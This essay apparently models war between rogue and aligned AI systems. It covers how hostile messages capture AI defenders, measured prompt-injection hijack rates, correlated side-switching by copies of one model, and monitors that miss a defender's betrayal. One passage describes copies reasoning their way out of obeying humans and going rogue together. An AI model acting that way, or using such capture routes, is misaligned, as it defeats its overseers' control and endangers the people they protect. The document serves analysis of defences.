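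T = 2/(q − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c*(q − 2γ) / (q − 2γ − c*q))]

Having many defenders gives almost no protection against an attack that spreads from one to the next, because the time needed to infect them all grows only with the logarithm of their number. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

Carriers misbehave only some of the time. Gu and colleagues write α for the probability that a carrier misbehaves in a given round, so if a share c of the defenders are carriers, the share seen misbehaving is αc. If α were 25% and an operator saw 10% of the defenders misbehaving, 40% would be carriers.

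### A worked run

In a war, what matters is the rogue side's share of all compute. Calling that share R and writing β for q/2 gives a simpler equation:

R(t+1) = R + βR(1 − R) − γR

Here β is the rate at which rogue compute captures more compute. It combines how often defenders receive messages from the rogue side with how often a hostile message works. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of rogue compute that the aligned side wins back in each step by finding captured copies and cleaning or restarting them. The threshold condition is now β > γ.

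If a rogue side starts with 10% of the compute, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, then after one step R is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.135. In *Agent Smith*'s terms, β = 0.5 is the worst case, in which every contact between a carrier and a clean answerer succeeds. The table continues this run and compares it with one in which recovery is five times as fast.

| Step | Rogue share, γ = 0.1 | Aligned side's chance at m = 2 | Rogue share, γ = 0.5 |
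|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 91.3% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 37.7% | 73.1% | 7.9% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 58.5% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 53.5% | 42.9% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Eventually | 80.0% | 5.9% | 0% |

With slow recovery, the rogue side's share passes one half at the seventh step and settles at 1 − γ/β, or 80%. With γ = 0.5, recovery only just matches capture, so the share falls slowly, taking 20 steps to drop below 5%.

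The second result is too optimistic for a war. The equation treats the rogue side's own 10 units as if the aligned side could clean and restart them like captured defenders. If those units are out of reach, only the captured part can recover:

R(t+1) = R + βR(1 − R) − γ(R − 0.10)

With β and γ both at 0.5, the rogue share now rises to 31.6% and stays there, and the aligned side's chance of winning at m = 2 drops to 82.4%. There is no longer a threshold below which the problem disappears, because the original attackers keep trying. Fast recovery still helps a great deal, but it has to continue as long as the attackers have machines.

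These equations assume that captured defenders switch sides. An attack that only disables a defender cannot spread this way, because a disabled defender sends no messages.

### A defence and its price

Cowpox, an earlier defence against the infection in *Agent Smith*, released a "cure" image that spread more readily than the harmful one. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that agents then fixate on the cure image instead. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, the variety of images that agents retrieved over 64 rounds was 41% to 60% of normal with the cure and 27% to 29% with no defence.

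Their own defence checks each agent separately before it talks to anyone. The agent privately rehearses upcoming conversations while playing several characters. In a clean agent, the characters tend to choose different images and say different things, whereas in an infected agent they keep choosing the harmful image. If the rehearsals are too uniform, the agent deletes its newest image or, if the infection seems older, repeatedly splits its memory in half to find the harmful image.

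In a population of 128 agents, the defence cut the share ever infected from over 95% to at most 5.47% (seven agents). In most tests, no other agents were infected after the defence had cleaned the first carriers. In terms of the equation, the defence raised γ and brought the chance of transmission close to zero.

Variety stayed at or near its normal level on three of the four models that Ma and colleagues tested, but fell to 54% on the fourth. In a separate test of its clean-up method, the defence also deleted about a fifth of the harmless images. It wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of clean agents and doubled the running time.

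For a side that is far ahead, the defence would be worth the loss of useful work. If the defence halves the useful work from each aligned unit, a 90:10 contest becomes 45:10, and the aligned side's chance at m = 2 falls from 98.8% to 95.3%. In the worked run with slow recovery, capture eventually reduced the same chance to 5.9%.

It is unclear how far this carries over to guarded systems. The simulated agents met at random, accepted whatever image they received, and had no human supervisors. All the agents in a run used the same small model, which Ma and colleagues say makes infection easier. A defender at a power station would probably talk to a few known partners through channels that somebody checks, so its β should be lower.

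Other simplifications make the simulated attack look too weak. A real attacker would change the message once it stopped working, but β is constant in the equation. An intruder who controlled a software-update server could capture thousands of defenders at once, without waiting for them to meet. But the equation also leaves out patching, which would stop a recovered defender from falling for the same trick twice. The equation is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how many days a network would last.

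### How often hostile text works

Nobody has measured β for a network of AI defenders at war, but developers and security companies have measured how often hostile text hijacks a single agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with leading AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in simulated office, coding and computer tasks. In nearly all the tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

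Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring if attackers can easily make many attempts. At that rate, 140 independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, and successes in the competition kept growing roughly in line with attempts. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. However, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

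Newer models are better at resisting a set of attacks selected from such competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts hijacks Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The best model from another developer in its comparison was hijacked in 9.2% of cases, and most were between 24% and 53%. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

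These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. It succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. An extra filter that inspects material before the model acts on it reduced the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions.

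Every successful hijacking in the unfiltered test was of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. A modeller should therefore estimate β for the whole system that a defender runs on, including any weaker model that sometimes takes over.

How easily a defender can be captured also depends on its task. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that all 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed when the models were using a web browser, but hand-written attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time in a coding test. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly in the browser, where most attacks have come. A good score in the browser is therefore weak evidence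 that a model will resist capture when its job as a defender is to write code.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of β is an OpenAI test of messages between agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a message board with planted instructions, for example to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. If each defender read one message from a randomly chosen system at every step, and hostile messages succeeded 52% of the time, β would be 0.52, almost the same as in the worked run. But OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, and an agent that obeys a message does not necessarily pass it on.

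The next table shows the results of putting some of the measured rates into the equation in which the rogue side keeps its original 10 units, with γ = 0.1 and assuming one exposure per step at the success rate given. The tests define an exposure differently, so the results only indicate how sensitive the model is to β.

| Source of β | β | Rogue share eventually | Aligned side's chance at m = 2 |
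|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks, 15 attempts | 0.010 | 11.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed attacks, 15 attempts | 0.085 | 26.6% | 88.4% |
| Fable 5.1, trained attacker, with filter | 0.128 | 41.0% | 67.5% |
| Fable 5.1, trained attacker, no filter | 0.569 | 84.5% | 3.3% |

Three of the four rows concern the same product, and the side using it is almost certain to win or almost certain to lose depending on the attacker and the filter. A rogue AI fighting for control of the future would have good reason to train against its targets first, so the rates for trained attackers are probably the better starting point, even though they come from tests that favour the attacker.

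## Modelling failure shared by copies of one model

In *Agent Smith*, the infection spread from one agent to the next. Copies of one model can also fail together without any contact between them, because they all run the same weights. If a message, an order or a piece of news makes one copy change sides, it will probably do the same to any other copy that receives it, so a million copies can't be counted as a million independent defenders.

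Correlated failure means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Copies of a model don't behave identically, because their outputs are partly random and each copy has its own instructions, tools and memory. A hostile email that reaches one copy may make only that copy change sides, whereas a bad software update or a headline reaches all of them.

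Krueger argues that every copy could go rogue at once without any of them having planned it. A model may think for longer in use than it ever did in testing, and conclude that obeying humans is not the best way to serve its own values. One copy could then explain this conclusion to the rest. A model may also have a potential to grab power that appears only in a new kind of situation, and a worldwide news event would put most copies in that situation together. The outbreak of a war between AI systems would be such an event. Investigators would find no plot beforehand, because the copies would not know what they were going to do.

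### A defensive program that failed everywhere

Ordinary defensive software has already failed in this way. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and monitors the computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike sends it new configuration files several times a day so it can detect new methods of attack.

On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), the file could crash any Windows machine that ran a recent version of Falcon and downloaded the file between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices went down, mainly because of a mismatch in the software's inputs. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown* describes television stations going off air, flights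 being disrupted and hospitals cancelling appointments.

The machines had the same flaw and received the same file, through the channel meant to protect them from new attacks. No attacker took part, and no machine infected another. The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, but recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows machines were back online on July 29, ten days after the file's release.

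In a contest model, these machines would count as idle. Suppose a program with the same reach ran on 54 of the aligned side's 90 units. If all 54 crashed, the aligned side would have 36 units against the misaligned side's 10, and a 92.8% chance of winning at m = 2. If a hostile file made those 54 units switch sides instead, the misaligned side would have 64 units, and the aligned side's chance would be 24.0%.

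### The effective number of defenders

The usual measure of how closely two systems' failures go together is their correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. If every pair among N systems has the same correlation, the effective number of independent systems is:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Let v be the variance of one system's outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If N systems are independent, the fraction that fails has variance v/N. A correlation of ρ between the systems raises this variance to v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. N_eff is the number of independent systems that would give the same variance.

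N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, however large N becomes. A million copies with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a tester could easily miss, reduces the million to the equivalent of about 100.

### One lineage or five

The formula describes how much the number of failures varies, but a modeller needs to know how that variation affects the odds of winning. Take the 90:10 split again, and suppose that each lineage switches sides as a whole with probability p and otherwise stays loyal. One aligned side runs all 90 units on a single lineage, while another runs 18 units on each of five independent lineages.

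At m = 1, the two are equally safe. Full switching leaves the total compute in the conflict unchanged, so the aligned side's chance of winning equals its remaining share. That share averages 0.9 × (1 − p) whether or not the lineages switch together, which is 81% when p = 0.1.

This equality holds only for switching. If the lineages idle instead, the chance at m = 1 is 81% with one lineage and 88.8% with five. Idling the first 18 units lowers the aligned side's chance only slightly, while idling all 90 reduces it to zero, so the aligned side does better when the units are less likely to all go idle at once.

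Now suppose the side with more compute always wins. With one lineage and p = 0.1, the aligned side loses 10% of the time. With five, it still leads by 54 to 46 after two have switched and trails by 36 to 64 after three. It therefore loses only if at least three switch:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%

The benefit disappears if each lineage has a more than 50% chance of switching. At p = 0.6, the aligned side loses 60% of the time with one lineage and 68% with five lineages. The next table gives the aligned side's chance of winning at several levels of decisiveness.

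| | One lineage, p = 0.1 | Five, p = 0.1 | One lineage, p = 0.6 | Five, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| m = 2 | 88.9% | 91.2% | 39.5% | 30.5% |
| m = 4 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 26.8% |
| Larger side always wins | 90.0% | 99.1% | 40.0% | 31.7% |

Diversity hurts at p = 0.6 because it makes the loss more predictable. With several independent lineages, the fraction of systems that switches sides tends to stay near its average. That helps if the aligned side can survive the average loss. If it can't, it survives only when fewer systems switch than average, and a single lineage has a 40% chance of staying entirely loyal.

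Majority votes work the same way. The 2026 paper *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested AI models that grade other agents' work by having one model vote repeatedly on the same item. On items where single votes were usually wrong, they were right 10.5% of the time, while a majority of five was right only 4.4% of the time.

The aligned side's chance of losing also depends on the number of lineages, and adding lineages doesn't always reduce it. This table gives that chance when the larger side always wins.

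| Equal, independent lineages | Switches needed to lose | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 19.0% | 51.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 5.2% | 34.8% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% | 15.0% | 83.4% |

Two equal lineages are worse for the aligned side than one, because it loses if either switches. Each lineage is half of the aligned side, which exceeds the break-even fraction of 44.4% for a 90:10 split. Extra compute doesn't solve this, because the break-even fraction never reaches one half under full switching. If failed lineages idled instead of switching, the aligned side would lose only if both failed, and its chance of losing at p = 0.1 would fall to 1%.

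Unequal sizes can also cancel the benefit of having several lineages. Suppose one lineage runs on 54 of the 90 units and four others run on 9 each. The aligned side loses if the large lineage switches and wins if it stays, even if all the others switch. The chance of losing is therefore exactly p, the same as with a single lineage. As well as counting lineages, a modeller should check whether any one of them runs on more than the break-even fraction of the aligned side's compute.

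### Common causes

Different lineages may not be independent either. Reliability engineers call an event a common cause when it disables components meant to back each other up, such as a flood in a basement that holds both a pump and its spare.

The simplest common-cause model for lineages adds one number. With probability ρ, all five lineages do the same thing, so they all switch with probability p and otherwise all stay. The rest of the time, each behaves independently. The correlation between any two lineages is then exactly ρ. If the larger side always wins and p = 0.1, the chance of losing is:

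ρ × 10% + (1 − ρ) × 0.86%

A correlation of only 0.1 doubles the risk, from 0.86% to 1.8%.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases, and the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

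In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages, written by different companies' agents, often failed on identical sets of cases.

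Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times, which is also the number of cases on which programs within each language failed together. Voting removed the faults found in only one program but left the shared ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs in a group, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

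The standard explanation, by the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee, is that some cases are hard for everyone, so programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. The same can happen to lineages. Suppose that in nine conflicts out of ten each lineage has a 1% chance of switching, and that in the tenth some argument or opportunity appeals to almost every model and raises the chance to 91%. The average is still 10%, and the lineages behave independently within each conflict. Yet an aligned side with five lineages loses 9.9% of the time, almost as often as a side with one.

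The correlation between lineages in this example is 0.81. The simple common-cause model with the same correlation gives an 8.3% chance of losing, so ρ alone doesn't determine the risk. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that, for panels of AI judges, the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. When errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

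*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's idea to AI systems that check each other's work. The chance that one system introduces a flaw and the other misses it is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how far they tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose a defender changes sides in 10% of conflicts, and its monitor would miss a betrayal in 10% of conflicts. If these failures are independent, 1% of conflicts involve an undetected betrayal. If the monitor fails mainly in the situations that cause the defender to change sides, the share can approach 10%. This overlap is more likely when the monitor and defender come from the same model lineage.

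### How alike models' mistakes are

Researchers have measured ρ for mistakes, among copies of one model and among models from different companies, but nobody has measured it for changing sides.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents running the small open model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 in markets of 5 to 40 agents, and the market was no more accurate than one agent alone. The correlation between models from four different families was 0.40, at which ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

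*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of different models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

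Later work with stronger models found a similar pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that on the main dataset they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Samples of ten human answers to the same kinds of question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

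Hossain and colleagues tested leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on a standard test. These three each chose the better of two responses at least 91% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models, though from different companies, were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

The highest correlation between the errors of models from different companies comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the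 same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, so the comparison is loose.

The reason models are so similar is less clear. Begin and colleagues attribute this to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model favour the responses people or other models rate more highly. In the Tulu 3 models, whose developers released versions from before and after this stage, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. But Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a related method and found that the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so preference training doesn't always have the same effect.

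In Hossain and colleagues' test, mixing strong and weak models increased independence more than mixing companies did. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. An aligned side would face a similar trade-off, since a weaker lineage adds independence but does less with each unit of compute.

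Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose lineages without access to their weights. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. Smaller savings, after a correction for how often each character appeared, suggested that the two models produced text more differently. Pairs with smaller savings shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

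The effect was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for the models' abilities and for similarity in the meaning of their answers. Shared failure beyond chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in meaning alone did not predict this shared failure. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a group of models chosen this way is more reliable.

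### How much agreement is too much

All these studies compare models with a baseline for how independent models would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the result depends heavily on that baseline. Two students taking the same exam will both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so their errors will overlap even if neither copies. Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used (Garg worked on both papers), with a baseline that lets questions differ in difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

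The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. The method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models in the sample share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the models on the larger leaderboard share some failures that difficulty doesn't explain, and that the data from the smaller one is inconclusive.

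One way around this problem is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators. On the main dataset, this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy it would have if its members' errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues used the mistakes of small open models, and the correlation among leading models barely changed. These checks weaken the objection, though both would miss questions that are hard only for leading models.

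The odds of winning a war depend on the raw correlation. If two lineages switch sides together, the aligned side loses both, whether they switched because they were unusually alike or because the situation would have turned almost any model. The baseline matters when the aligned side chooses a remedy. It can look for a different lineage if the two are alike, but if the situation would turn almost any model, another lineage will help little. The aligned side then has to prevent the situation or keep some defences that don't depend on AI models.

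### From shared mistakes to shared betrayal

Correlated errors on tests do not show that models' betrayals would also be correlated. A mistake on a test usually reflects a lack of knowledge or skill, while betrayal depends on a system's goals. Two models could share misconceptions about geometry but have quite different goals, or make different mistakes and both seek power. Mistakes on these tests are also common, while betrayal may be rare, and a correlation measured on common events may not hold for rare ones.

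The two would be linked if they shared causes. Ghanem lists what AI systems can share, including training data, an ancestor model, the alignment procedure, and the tools and instructions around the model. Switching to another vendor changes the alignment procedure and perhaps the ancestor, but different vendors still train on much of the same public text. A poisoned document in that text could plant the same loyalty in several lineages. If developers also use similar safety tests, the models that pass may share whatever misaligned aims those tests miss.

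The Tulu 3 result is suggestive here because preference training shapes a model's behaviour as well as its answers. If the training also makes models' aims more alike, the models could become more likely to all be loyal or all be disloyal. That would raise the correlation, but p could still be high or low.

An enemy could cause more shared failures than the average correlation between models suggests. Researchers measure correlation on questions that were not chosen to defeat every model at once, but a rogue side would search for an input that does. In the hijacking competition, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too, even though the attackers were not trying to hit several lineages together.

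A direct test of ρ would run several lineages through the same scenarios, each offering a chance to betray the operator, and record which models did so in each scenario. Reporting one rate of misconduct per model, as is usual, gives p but not ρ. Without such a test, a modeller can only try a range of values for ρ. The next table shows the results of using the measured error correlations in the simple common-cause model, for five equal lineages with p = 0.1 and a larger side that always wins.

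| Source of ρ | ρ | Effective number of lineages | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 5.0 | 0.86% |
| Six leading and five small models, as judges | 0.19 | 2.8 | 2.6% |
| Nine models from seven families, as judges | 0.39 | 2.0 | 4.4% |
| Three leading models, as judges | 0.56 | 1.5 | 6.0% |
| Three models, as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 | 7.9% |
| One lineage in all but name | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0% |

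If betrayal were as correlated as the leading models' mistakes, using five lineages would cut the risk from 10% to 6%. Five independent lineages would cut it to below 1%. Halving each lineage's chance of switching sides, from 10% to 5%, would lower the risk with five correlated lineages from 6% to 2.9%. With correlations this high, making each lineage more trustworthy helps the aligned side more than adding lineages, since even an unlimited number would leave the risk at about 5.6%.

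## Modelling allies who expect to fight each other

Defenders can stay loyal to their owners and still distrust each other, because their owners may be rivals. Two countries might agree that a rogue AI has to be stopped, yet each might expect to fight the other afterwards over who controls the world. That expectation can weaken the aligned side before any system changes sides, since each member has to decide how much of its resources to use against the common enemy and how much to save for the later fight.

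### Two fights for one prize

Suppose A and B are allies, C is their enemy, and the prize is worth V. The decisiveness m is 1, everyone can spend as much as they like, and whatever they spend is gone. A and B first fight C, adding their efforts together. If they win, they fight each other for the whole prize. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, solve this two-stage contest by working backwards from the last fight.

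In the last fight, each side does best by spending V/4. Each then wins half the time, so its expected net gain is V/2 − V/4 = V/4. Together the two sides spend V/2, which is half the prize.

In the first fight, therefore, C is fighting for V and each ally for only V/4. Let X be the allies' combined effort, x_C their enemy's, and T the total. Everyone keeps adding effort until one more unit gains exactly what it costs:

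Each ally: (V/4) × x_C / T² = 1

Enemy: V × X / T² = 1

The enemy therefore spends four times as much as the two allies together (x_C = 4V/25 against X = V/25) and wins 80% of the time. Each ally nets 0.03V on average. If all three had fought separately, each would have netted V/9, or about 0.111V.

The alliance has two problems. The later fight between the allies wastes half the prize, and each ally would rather leave the present fight to the other. To separate the effects of these problems, the table adds a case in which the allies can commit to an equal split, and one in which they merge into a single contestant and share whatever it gains.

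| Arrangement | Chance that A or B's side beats C | A and B each net | C nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 66.7% | 0.111V | 0.111V |
| Allies who will fight later | 20.0% | 0.030V | 0.640V |
| Allies who will split equally | 33.3% | 0.111V | 0.444V |
| Allies who merge | 50.0% | 0.125V | 0.250V |

Guaranteed peace between the allies only restores what they would have earned separately. They gain from joining forces only if they also stop free-riding on each other, and even then they gain little. In every case, the enemy does better than if A and B had never allied.

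More allies make the problem worse. With n allies, the last fight is worth V/n² to each, and their combined chance of beating a lone enemy is 1/(n² + 1). That is 10% for three allies and 3.8% for five.

In a model Joan Esteban and József Sákovics published in 2003, three contestants face costs that rise faster than their efforts, and no two of them ever want to ally against the third. Economists call this the alliance puzzle, since real alliances are common.

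### Ways out of the puzzle

One way to avoid this problem is to assume that allies' strengths are fixed, rather than letting allies choose how hard to fight. Bloch's (2010) survey, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, shows that under this assumption an alliance neither helps nor harms its members if m is 1. Alliances benefit their members if two forces are worth more combined than the sum of their separate strengths, as the ratio formula implies whenever m is above 1.

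If three contestants have strengths of 40, 30 and 30, and m is 2, each weaker contestant wins 26.5% of the time when all three fight separately. If the two weaker contestants ally, they beat the strongest 69.2% of the time. Each then has an even chance in the fight between them, so each wins 34.6% of the time overall. In a four-player version that Bloch describes, if the strongest player is stronger than the two weakest combined, the three weaker players first ally against the strongest. If they win, the two weakest ally against the third member of their alliance.

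Limits on spending can also make an alliance worthwhile. Bloch describes a model by Dan Kovenock and Kai Konrad in which the highest spender always wins. Suppose the strongest player can spend at most 0.3 of the prize's value and the two others 0.2 each. If all three compete separately, the strongest nets 0.1 and the others nothing. If the two weaker players pool their efforts, the model's formulas give each of them 0.15 and the strongest nothing, even though the allies still fight each other at the end.

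Konishi and Pan (2019), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, keep free choice of effort but let allies' efforts complement each other, so that each ally's work makes the other's more valuable. They combine the efforts e of an alliance's members into a joint effort E:

E = (Σ e^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 the efforts add up, and as σ rises towards 1 they become more complementary. The next table applies the model to two allies who face a lone enemy and will fight each other later.

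| σ | One unit from each ally counts as | Chance of beating the enemy | Each ally nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 units | 20.0% | 0.030V |
| 1/2 | 4 units | 33.3% | 0.056V |
| 2/3 | 8 units | 50.0% | 0.094V |
| 3/4 | 16 units | 66.7% | 0.139V |

The alliance starts to beat fighting separately at a σ of about 0.705, where one unit from each ally, combined, has the effect of more than ten units from the enemy. An alliance in which one member has the sensors and the other has the only means of responding might come close to this high threshold, but two data centres running similar models would not.

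Too much complementarity can also make an alliance useless. Konishi and Pan analyse four players who can join any alliance. At σ = 1/2, members leave every alliance. At σ = 3/4, two pairs are stable and each player nets 0.094V, compared with 0.063V if all four fight separately. At σ = 4/5, a larger alliance is always more attractive, so all four join the same one. They then have no outside enemy to fight, and the alliance only postpones the original four-way fight.

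With many players, alliances may not need complementary efforts. Garfinkel points out in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* that when members of every alliance free-ride, everyone wastes less on the fight. Four players in two pairs net the same 0.094V each even when efforts add up. A player who left one of the pairs would net 0.25V if the others stayed, but the other pair would then have reason to split as well, leaving each player with 0.063V. Garfinkel assumes that players foresee such chains of departures, and finds that stable alliances exist once there are enough players.

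### What people do in the laboratory

Ke, Konrad and Morath also tested the two-stage contest on people. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), two allies together put in half as much effort as their lone enemy, even when they knew they would share the prize peacefully. They put in still less when they expected to fight over it. Former allies then fought each other harder than strangers did.

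The result on effort during the common fight seems fragile. In a 2010 draft of the paper, 240 students played 12 rounds, mostly for a prize of 450 tokens. Allies in that version together spent about as much as their enemy, and expecting a later fight made no clear difference. When allies then fought each other, they fought about as hard as strangers did, rather than harder. Neither version found that fighting side by side made people gentler towards each other afterwards.

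The rules of those experiments determined whether allies would fight each other, but Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, let the allies choose. In their experiment, 282 students played 24 rounds, again for 450 tokens. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or fight for all of it. If only one voted to fight, the fight went ahead nine times in ten.

Many alliances broke up, although a player who cared only about money would always have split the prize. An equal share was worth 225 tokens, while a fight between two sensible players was worth 112.5 to each. Even the smaller share of a 30:70 split was worth 135.

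| Version | Victorious alliances that fought internally |
|---|---|
| Equal split on offer | 24.0% |
| 70:30 split on offer | 54.5% |
| Equal split, after private statements of intent | 27.5% |
| Equal split, after public statements of intent | 25.4% |

The unequal offer more than doubled the rate of infighting, mainly because players offered 30% rejected it. Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each on fighting, so a typical fight left each with about 60 tokens, less than half the 30% share. Players seem to have cared about how they did compared with their partner, as well as about their own winnings.

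The prospect of infighting also weakened the alliance during the common fight. Under the unequal split, each ally contributed about 17 fewer tokens, from an estimated baseline of 54. Allies who had contributed more than their partner were more likely to demand a fight, and both fought harder when the gap between their contributions was bigger.

Promises of peace did not reduce infighting. When statements were public, players promised to split 88.9% of the time. About one in ten members of winning alliances publicly promised peace and then voted to fight, roughly twice the share who did so after a private statement. But when a player publicly announced a plan to fight their partner, the partner put in about 31 fewer tokens against the common enemy.

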